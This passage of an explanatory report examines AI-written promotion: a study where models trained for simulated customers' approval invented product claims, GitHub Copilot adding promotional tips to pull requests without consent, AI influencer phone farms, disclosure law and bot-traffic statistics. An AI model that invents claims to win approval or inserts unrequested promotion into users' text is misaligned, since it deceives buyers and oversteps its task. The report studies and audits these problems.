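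- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of the two pitches.

For text feedback, training tries to reduce

loss = −log P(preferred pitch | product) − λ × sum over customers of log P(customer's thoughts | product, both pitches).

El and Zou set λ to 1; setting it to 0 would leave only rejection fine-tuning. Neither method rewards accuracy, and the simulated customers are shown only the pitches. If a pitch for the Birch includes a made-up claim about metal hinges and 12 of the 20 customers like the pitch, the model learns from it.

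Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o compared the pitches with the product descriptions and flagged misrepresentation. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

| Model and training | Comparisons won | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
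| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The "sales" are choices by simulated customers, and 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons instead of the 50% expected by chance. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole rise comes from one of those runs. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

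Qwen's misrepresentation rose more steeply, but training hardly improved its sales. When El and Zou described the customers by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, they found better evidence that sales and misrepresentation rise together. Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of comparisons in that test, and its misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, increasing in every run.

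The models also wrote election messages and social media posts. On social media, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of comparisons, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same training, Llama also won more of its followers' votes, but its share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In elections, disinformation rose in all four combinations of model and training when voters' profiles included life stories, but did not change on average when the profiles had only demographic traits. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less truthful, but not consistently.

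The main limit is that the audience was simulated. Real customers can look up a product, return it or write an angry review, and El and Zou accept that this might discourage invented details. They also asked people to compare pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But the participants didn't buy anything, and the test doesn't show whether false claims caused the preference.

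El and Zou argue that simulated customers would be a realistic test if AI agents did the shopping, because the real customer would then also be a model. That is a fair point, but a good shopping agent would compare the pitch with other sources, which the simulated customers couldn't do.

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, so a prompt that asks for honesty is weak evidence of honest output. An auditor could compare samples from before and after training, but would need roughly 36,000 pitches from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dishonest pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%. Checking every pitch against the product sheet before publication is more practical.

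### Who controls the account

Some AI influencers are famous for being artificial. *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) profiles five of them, including the models Shudu Gram and Milla Sofia and a grandmother who is friendly with the Biebers. But someone who sees one of their pictures in a feed may not know that the influencer is artificial.

Other operators try to pass as ordinary users. Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), runs AI-generated accounts from a "phone farm", a large collection of real smartphones. According to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, the company said on its website that its system "mimics natural user interaction on physical devices" to make the content look human to platforms' algorithms. AI made the accounts and posts, and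 a person did the last 5% of the work.

In late 2025, a hacker broke into Doublespeed, which uses a phone farm to run AI influencers on TikTok. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that the company managed at least hundreds of accounts, which often promoted products without the required disclosure. The hacker could take control of more than 1,000 phones and, according to Futurism, see which TikTok accounts each phone ran. Doublespeed didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

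A hacker later got into one of its systems again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. A brand that rents such accounts therefore can't be sure who will post in its name.

AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 automated TikTok accounts that had published over 43,000 posts, almost all made with generative AI. The posts had received more than 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 each on average, though a few very popular posts may account for much of the total. They included fake medical advice and sexualised images, so these aren't figures for advertising.

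To find out who controls Maya, an auditor can ask the agency who holds her passwords, who approves her posts and which other accounts the agency runs. An outsider has less evidence. If many accounts praise the Birch in nearly the same words, they may belong to a network, but the similar wording could also come from an ordinary affiliate programme that sends everyone the same script.

### Whether the experience happened

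Juul (2026) reports in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"), written for the Danish fact-checker TjekDet, that legitimate Danish firms have also begun using AI-generated people and made-up customer stories, a method TjekDet had previously associated with foreign scammers. TjekDet showed three examples to Denmark's consumer council, which judged all three misleading.

Invented experience of a product can do more harm in health advertising. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. A vice-president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, told MediaPost that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits".

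The auditor can therefore mark as false any sentence in which Maya reports using the Birch, even if the ear pads are comfortable. Maya can still describe the ear pads from the product sheet, or quote a real buyer and make clear whose experience it was. If she quotes a buyer, the auditor should ask for the order record and the buyer's original words, because a model asked to polish "fine for short trips" could easily turn it into "perfect for commuting".

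### Who paid for a line in finished work

Promotion can also appear in work that nobody meant as an advertisement. In an experiment, Tang's chatbot added a mention of Canva to a teacher's cover letter. Something similar happened outside an experiment in March 2026 on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code.

A colleague of developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, to correct a typo in a pull request, a proposed change to shared code with a description for other programmers to read. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI slop is infecting GitHub* (2026), Copilot fixed the typo but also added a line to the description that promoted Copilot and Raycast, a productivity app. TechSpot's *GitHub disables Copilot PR edits* reports that Manson was most troubled that Copilot had changed someone else's text without consent.

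Heise reports that a search found the same line in about 11,000 pull requests. Similar tips, some for Slack and Microsoft Teams, appeared in 1.5 million. The text came with a hidden comment that read "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", which suggests that GitHub's software inserted a prepared message that the model didn't write.

Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice-president, confirmed the practice on 30 March and said that GitHub had switched it off. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *GitHub Copilot ads in PRs were due to a "programming logic issue"*, the company apologised and said that it had wanted to share new ways of using Copilot, but that the Raycast tip had appeared more often than intended. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that GitHub wasn't testing ads and that a bug had put existing product tips in the wrong place. Raycast's developers denied having an advertising deal, and Woodward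 said there were no such deals with partners.

The bug explains where the tips appeared, but someone had still written them to promote Copilot, which was self-promotion. For the Raycast part, both companies deny a deal and no contract has surfaced, so the right finding is "no evidence of payment". The tips looked like an ad to the programmer reading the description, whether or not anyone paid for them.

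An operator can catch such lines by comparing the text before and after an agent edits it. A request to fix one typo should change one word, so an extra sentence with a product name stands out. The comparison is harder when the agent writes the whole text, as it did for the cover letter. The auditor can then search the text for brands that appear in neither the user's request nor the source material, and ask the operator where they came from.

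### What the law requires

General advertising law already applies to paid posts, whoever or whatever writes them. Several newer rules deal with invented people and AI-generated content.

| Rule | What it covers | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on fake reviews | Reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or didn't use the product | 21 October 2024 |
| New York's synthetic performer law | AI-generated people in visual advertisements | 9 June 2026 |
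| EU visible label | Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and some text | 2 August 2026 |
| EU machine-readable mark | Output of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |

In the US, the FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials bans businesses from creating or selling a testimonial that misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. A business that buys such a testimonial is also liable if it knew or should have known it was false. An "AI-generated" label on Maya's profile might keep it from misleading people about whether she exists, but her account of three weeks of train rides would still be false.

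New York's law requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines this as a digital creation intended to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. An AI copy of a real celebrity falls outside that definition. Lawyers call such a copy a digital replica (Protzmann, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, 2026).

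The duty applies to a business that produces or creates the advertisement and actually knows it contains a synthetic performer. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and promotion for films or games that use the performer in the same way. It also exempts the media that publish an advertisement, so TikTok wouldn't be liable for showing Maya.

Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose applies even if nothing in the advertisement is misleading. This makes a violation easier to prove than deception. The penalties are small, though, at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* noted after the law took effect that New York was the only state with such a law and that California was considering a similar one.

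The EU's AI Act requires a visible label on "deep fakes", which it defines with reference to content that resembles "existing persons". In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, which appears to cover Maya. One of its examples is a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, which needs the standard label and can't use the lighter rules for creative works. An advertisement showing mice arguing about cheese needs no label. A court could still read "existing" more literally.

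Much written promotion does not need a visible AI label. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* explains that the labelling duty covers text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest and no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A made-up written review of the Birch would normally need no label, although it could still break consumer law. Shopping agents read mostly text, so much of the promotion most likely to influence them would lack the label.

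The separate machine-readable mark does cover text. The company that provides the AI system must add it, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. An agent could in principle use the mark to recognise AI-written reviews, but not to determine whether anyone had paid for them.

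### Whether the label survives reposting

Maya's post needs to disclose that she is artificial and that the maker of the Birch paid. On 31 August, Instagram announced an "AI-generated profile" label for accounts built around a synthetic person. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram will recommend such accounts less if they don't disclose what they are, which gives their owners a reason to use the label if Instagram can find those who don't. According to Net Influencer, human creators who use AI tools to edit photos or write captions don't need the label. Like the EU's mark, the label doesn't show whether anyone paid for a post.

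Platforms have often failed to label AI content. In an audit in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. A second audit in March 2026 found some improvement. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's AI that Meta's own Instagram recognised.

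Meta's AI marks its images as AI-generated in the file's metadata, which another platform has to read before it can show a label. A screenshot creates a new file without that metadata, and saving a picture from Instagram doesn't save the label shown beside it. An agency can avoid both problems by writing "AI-generated" and "Ad" on the image itself, and repeating them in the caption for agents that read only text.

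An auditor can test this by downloading, screenshotting and screen-recording Maya's post, then posting each version to a test account on another platform. The auditor should record which labels a person can see and which appear in the text an agent receives. The auditor should also show people the post in a moving feed, because a label that is obvious in a still picture may go unnoticed as someone scrolls. *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing*, a study by the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, used fast-scrolling conditions.

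A label may not change how a post affects people, even if they notice it. *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) found that disclosures and a short lesson about AI influencers both helped people recognise them, but people who recognised them still compared themselves with the influencers in harmful ways. The study measured well-being, not purchases, but its result resembles that of the sponsored-books experiment, in which more than half of the people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. So even if every label survives, an auditor should check that the claims in Maya's post are true.

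## Judging what agents and paid content add to the dead internet theory

When a shopping agent repeats a post by an AI influencer, one AI system has written the promotion and another has read it. Some people see the spread of such content as support for the dead internet theory, the claim that most online activity and content now comes from automated systems. The original version also included the claim that this was a deliberate plot.

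### A forum thread and its three claims

In January 2021, a forum user called IlluminatiPirate started a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake". Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) quotes the journalist Kaitlyn Tiffany's description of it. IlluminatiPirate wrote that the internet had died in 2016 or early 2017 and was now "empty and devoid of people". According to the theory, AI had produced much of the supposedly human content, and bots spread it, possibly with help from influencers paid by corporations. The alleged purpose was to control people's thoughts and get them to buy things, so paid promotion was part of the theory from the start.

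*The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021) brought the theory to readers of *The Atlantic*. The article opens with Twitter accounts that posted almost the same sentence about hating texting and received between 16,000 and 48,000 likes each. Real people also copy whatever gets likes, so these accounts are weak evidence for the theory, although some users saw them as possible support for it.

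The thread claimed that most traffic is automated, that most content is generated, and that someone directs it all. Many people who refer to the theory now mean only the first two claims. In *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, Rogelberg (2025) reports that Ohanian blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop" for killing much of the internet. Each claim needs its own evidence, because bots can add to traffic by reading pages without writing any content.

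### Whether most traffic is automated

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, writes that the dominance of bots has become "a measurable fact". Her main figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. In June 2026, bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages on that network. But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data on requests of every kind and found that bots made 35.5% of them between July and September.

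Both figures can be right. A browser that opens a page also fetches its images and scripts, which many bots skip. Suppose bots request 57.5 pages and people request 42.5, and each human visit causes 2.46 times as many requests in total as a bot's visit. The bots' share of all requests is then

57.5 ÷ (57.5 + 42.5 × 2.46) ≈ 35.5%.

Security companies count traffic on the sites and applications they protect, where attacks concentrate. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of traffic in 2025 to bots (40% "bad" and 13% harmless). HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, reports that about 50% of the traffic it sees is non-human. By comparison, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, attributes 35% of page views to bots.

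| Counter | What it counts | Automated share | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | 57.5% | Crawler controls and a content marketplace |
| Cloudflare | Requests of every kind | 35.5% | The same |
| Thales | Traffic on sites it protects | 53% | Bot protection |
| HUMAN Security | Interactions on its customers' sites | About 50% | Bot and fraud protection |
| Wikimedia | Page views on its own sites | 35% | No bot protection |

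A company's commercial interest can affect which figure it promotes, though it doesn't make the count wrong. Imperva, a Thales subsidiary, sells bot protection, and its summary, *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), moves quickly from the 53% figure to the risks of "uncontrolled automation".

All the counts depend on telling bots from people, and software mistakes each for the other. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misclassified 7% to 15% of real traffic. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes the opposite error at Wikimedia, where a surge of apparently human visitors from Brazil turned out to be bots. Human visits had seemed to be holding up, but Wikimedia's corrected figures showed them down by about 8%.

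A company can also change the bot share it reports by changing what it counts as a bot. Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026, simultaneously in the US, Germany and Singapore, and stayed at the new level. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

Request counts don't measure the number of visitors either. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the research engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. Suppose ten people look for headphones and open four pages each, while an eleventh uses an agent that opens 20. All 11 shoppers are human, but the agent makes a third of the 60 requests.

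The first claim is therefore true of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2026, but not of all requests. It also fits the thread's timeline badly, because in Thales's series people accounted for 61% of traffic in 2016 and 58% in 2017, when the internet had supposedly died. However, a separate Imperva study from about that time found that 52% of traffic was automated, so figures linked to the same company disagree.

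### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Most bots are not AI agents. They include search engine crawlers, price scrapers, attack software and crawlers that collect text for training models. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but their evidence is the non-human share of all traffic, which includes these other bots.

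Agents' own share of traffic is much smaller. Stu Solomon of HUMAN Security said that about 2% of the traffic the company observed came from agents, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). Osmonbekov reports that agent traffic in the company's data grew by 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that it remained a tiny percentage of the total.

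Cloudflare found similarly fast growth from a low base. Crawling in response to a user's action rose more than 15-fold in 2025, but AI bots, excluding Google's main crawler, made only 4.2% of requests for web pages. These counts probably miss some agents, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person. Thales says its AI figures cover only systems that identify themselves or trigger its security controls.

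Bot traffic may well keep growing. Cloudflare's chief executive expected bots to overtake people at the end of 2027, but they did so in June 2026. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer has since predicted 1,000 times as much bot traffic as human traffic. He was speaking on an earnings call, and Cloudflare sells ways to manage bots, so it has a commercial incentive to forecast high bot traffic.

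Whether agents influence purchases matters more to advertisers than whether they are a majority. One agent that reads 20 pages and recommends the Birch can matter more to the Birch's maker than a million visits from a training crawler. Bot counts also don't show whether an assistant is honest. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that browses products and quickly checks out, which could be helping a shopper or committing fraud.

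### Whether most content is generated, and who pays attention to it

The second claim has much weaker evidence, because none of the traffic figures measures who wrote a page. A good count of AI-written pages would need a random sample, a reliable way to detect AI text, and a rule for pages that a person and a model wrote together. Researchers would also have to decide whether a page that nobody opens counts as much as a popular one.

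Supporters of the theory have sometimes cited a forecast as evidence. In 2022, the futurist Timothy Shoup suggested that 99% or more of online content might be AI-generated by 2025 to 2030 if the language model GPT-3 "gets loose". Because this was a prediction about one scenario, it can't show what share of today's pages is AI-generated.

The figures for music are better because a streaming service can examine every upload. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks made up 1–3% of streams.

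Even the 1–3% overstates the human audience, because Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, such as plays by bots. But the low share doesn't prove that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which lowers their share. Deezer also published the figures alongside a new filter that it wanted people to use.

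Generated content can reach a large audience when platforms recommend it. The 354 automated TikTok accounts that AI Forensics studied received more than 4.5 billion views. The amount of generated content available is therefore a poor guide to how much of it people see.

Agents could expose people to bad content that they would rarely find themselves. A person looking for headphones rarely gets to the ninth review, so a bad generated review there does little harm. But Wadi and Ma found that shopping agents inspected more listings than people do, and Wikimedia Foundation engineers note that crawlers visit pages that people seldom request. A page with no human readers can still influence people if agents read it and repeat what it contains.

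### Whether someone directs it all

IlluminatiPirate accused the US government of "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population". Bot traffic and generated songs are not evidence of this, because they would look the same without a plot. Evidence would have to connect the separate operations, for example by showing shared control of accounts, common funding or orders from one place. The New Atlantis calls the theory fun but "not true, at least not yet".

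The evidence on paid content points to many small operations with similar incentives. Pouryousef and colleagues found that server owners inserted at least half of the ads in their census themselves. Microsoft found 31 separate companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. Each could expect to profit, so none needed instructions from a government.

Some of these operations are centrally run on a smaller scale, such as Doublespeed's network of TikTok accounts. But tracing 50 similar posts about the Birch to one such company would show only who was selling headphones. Boing Boing takes a similar view of the whole theory, arguing that ordinary capitalism explains the selling and that it happens in the open.

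### When agents read what other agents wrote

Suppose the maker of the Birch has a language model write 20 articles praising the headphones' comfort. An agent finds three of them and tells its user that reviewers consider the Birch comfortable. The user pastes this answer into a blog post about commuting. The next agent finds the articles and the blog post, and treats the post as another source that agrees.

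The blogger has nothing to disclose because they took no money, so the payment is now very hard to detect. An auditor should find the earliest page that makes the claim and count it and all its copies as one source. If 21 pages describe the ear pads in the same words and the oldest page belongs to the manufacturer, the agent has found only one opinion, and it is a paid one.

The promotion can also reach a later model through its training data. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.6% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare sorted by purpose was for training, according to TechnologyChecker. A model trained on the 21 pages might associate the Birch with comfort even if it reads none of them when answering a request.

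Experiments support parts of this loop. In one, AI search tools cited a made-up concept within a week of its publication. But that experiment didn't follow a paid claim from an advertiser's page to an agent's answer, then to a new page and a second answer.

A simple model shows what would make the loop strong or weak. Its numbers are only an illustration. Let *p* be the share of available pages that are promotional, and suppose agents pick each promotional page *s* times as readily as any other page. The promotional share of their picks is

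*ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 1.5, a modest preference raises the promotional share from 30% of the pages to 0.45 ÷ 1.15, or 39%, of what the agents use.

To close the loop, let *r* be the share of new pages that people or AI systems write from agents' answers. Assume that these pages are promotional as often as the agents' picks, and that 30% of all other new pages are promotional. If old pages are gradually replaced, *p* settles where

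*p* = 0.3 × (1 − *r*) + *r* × *ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

| Share of new pages written from agents' answers (*r*) | Pages that end up promotional | Agents' picks that end up promotional |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 39% |
| 20% | 32% | 42% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |

The loop adds little as long as most new pages come from sources other than agents' answers. When those answers make up 20% of new pages, the loop raises the promotional share of the agents' picks by only about three percentage points, less than the nine points that came from the agents' initial preference. The effect becomes serious when agents' answers supply a large part of what agents later read.

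Nobody has measured *p*, *s* or *r* for the open web. Experiments on agents' choices suggest that *s* varies a lot. Praise made a small AI model far more likely to pick a tool, while a "Sponsored" label made shopping agents less likely to pick a product. The model that uses *p*, *s* and *r* also puts all promotional pages in one group, although some are accurate and useful.

### Agents reading agents on Moltbook

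Researchers can study such a loop on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read a feed, post, comment and exchange private messages. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) point out in *How Agents Represent Humans* that a post can stay online, attract replies and later reappear in what other agents read. They used an archive exported in April 2026, with 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments from 103,408 agents.

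The study examined 5,248 statements in which agents judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. Of these, 68.5% concerned competence, and most of those were negative. Negative judgments made up about 40% to 46% of the stereotypes in each ten-day period. This shows that a theme can last on a network of agents, but not that the agents learned it from each other, because models with similar training could produce it independently.

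There was only about one comment per post, and earlier research that the study cites found the agents' interactions shallow. Another study it cites found posts in which agents told other agents to take some action, which is uncomfortably close to indirect prompt injection.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents gave less feedback to outsiders, as human communities often do. They found little sign of this. Exposure, the author's visibility and the choice of content explained the feedback better. If that holds for promotional posts, an advertiser wouldn't need to spend months earning a community's trust before posting about the Birch.

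Promotion did appear on Moltbook. The researchers removed promotional posts full of links, along with posts about cryptocurrency, because these interfered with their analysis of statements about humans. So they didn't measure how common promotion was or whether it changed what any agent recommended.

It is also unclear how far people steered the discussion. Each agent's owner can tell it what to post, but the archive contains the agents' posts and comments without those instructions. If a hundred agents praise the same product, they may have chosen to do so separately, or one person may control all hundred accounts. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know who owned the accounts and what instructions the owners gave.

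### Whether agents could filter out the promotion

Agents could instead reduce how much promotion people see. An agent can read 20 pages, discard the generated filler and paid praise, and give its user the two facts that matter. The web might then fill up with promotion that people rarely see. In the model, *s* would fall below 1. If agents picked promotional pages half as readily as other pages, promotional pages would make up 18% of their picks instead of 39%.

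A filter could do more. If it removed 80% of the promotional pages and wrongly removed 10% of the others, promotional pages would fall to about 13% of agents' picks, even if agents still preferred the ones that remained. Real filters may be less accurate. The one Luo and Chen tested discarded most of the legitimate recommendations.

For this outcome, the operator must first want the filter to work. An operator that earns 8% on each Birch sold has a reason to leave the Birch's promotion in. The agent also needs information about who paid for a page, which a mark for AI-written text doesn't provide.

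The agent then needs something better to read, which may be getting harder to find. TechnologyChecker reports that websites answered 37.3% of crawler requests with an error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.4% a year earlier. It counts these as blocked requests, although the same class of error includes missing pages. Since 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains. This default doesn't apply to agents fetching a page for a user, but publishers can block those too.

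Publishers have good reason to block agents that read their work without the user ever visiting. Rynne Whitnah of IBM points out that advertising pays for much of the news, and expects more publishers to keep their best content for paying human readers. The maker of the Birch has the opposite incentive and will keep its promotional articles open to every agent. If publishers blocked agents from half of the non-promotional pages in the model, promotional pages would rise from 30% to 46% of those agents could read, and from 39% to 56% of those they picked.

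Operators can avoid this by paying for access. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, though Cloudflare sells tools for this market and benefits if it grows. An operator that sells ads to pay for such agreements would bring back the conflict of interest that the filter was meant to remove.
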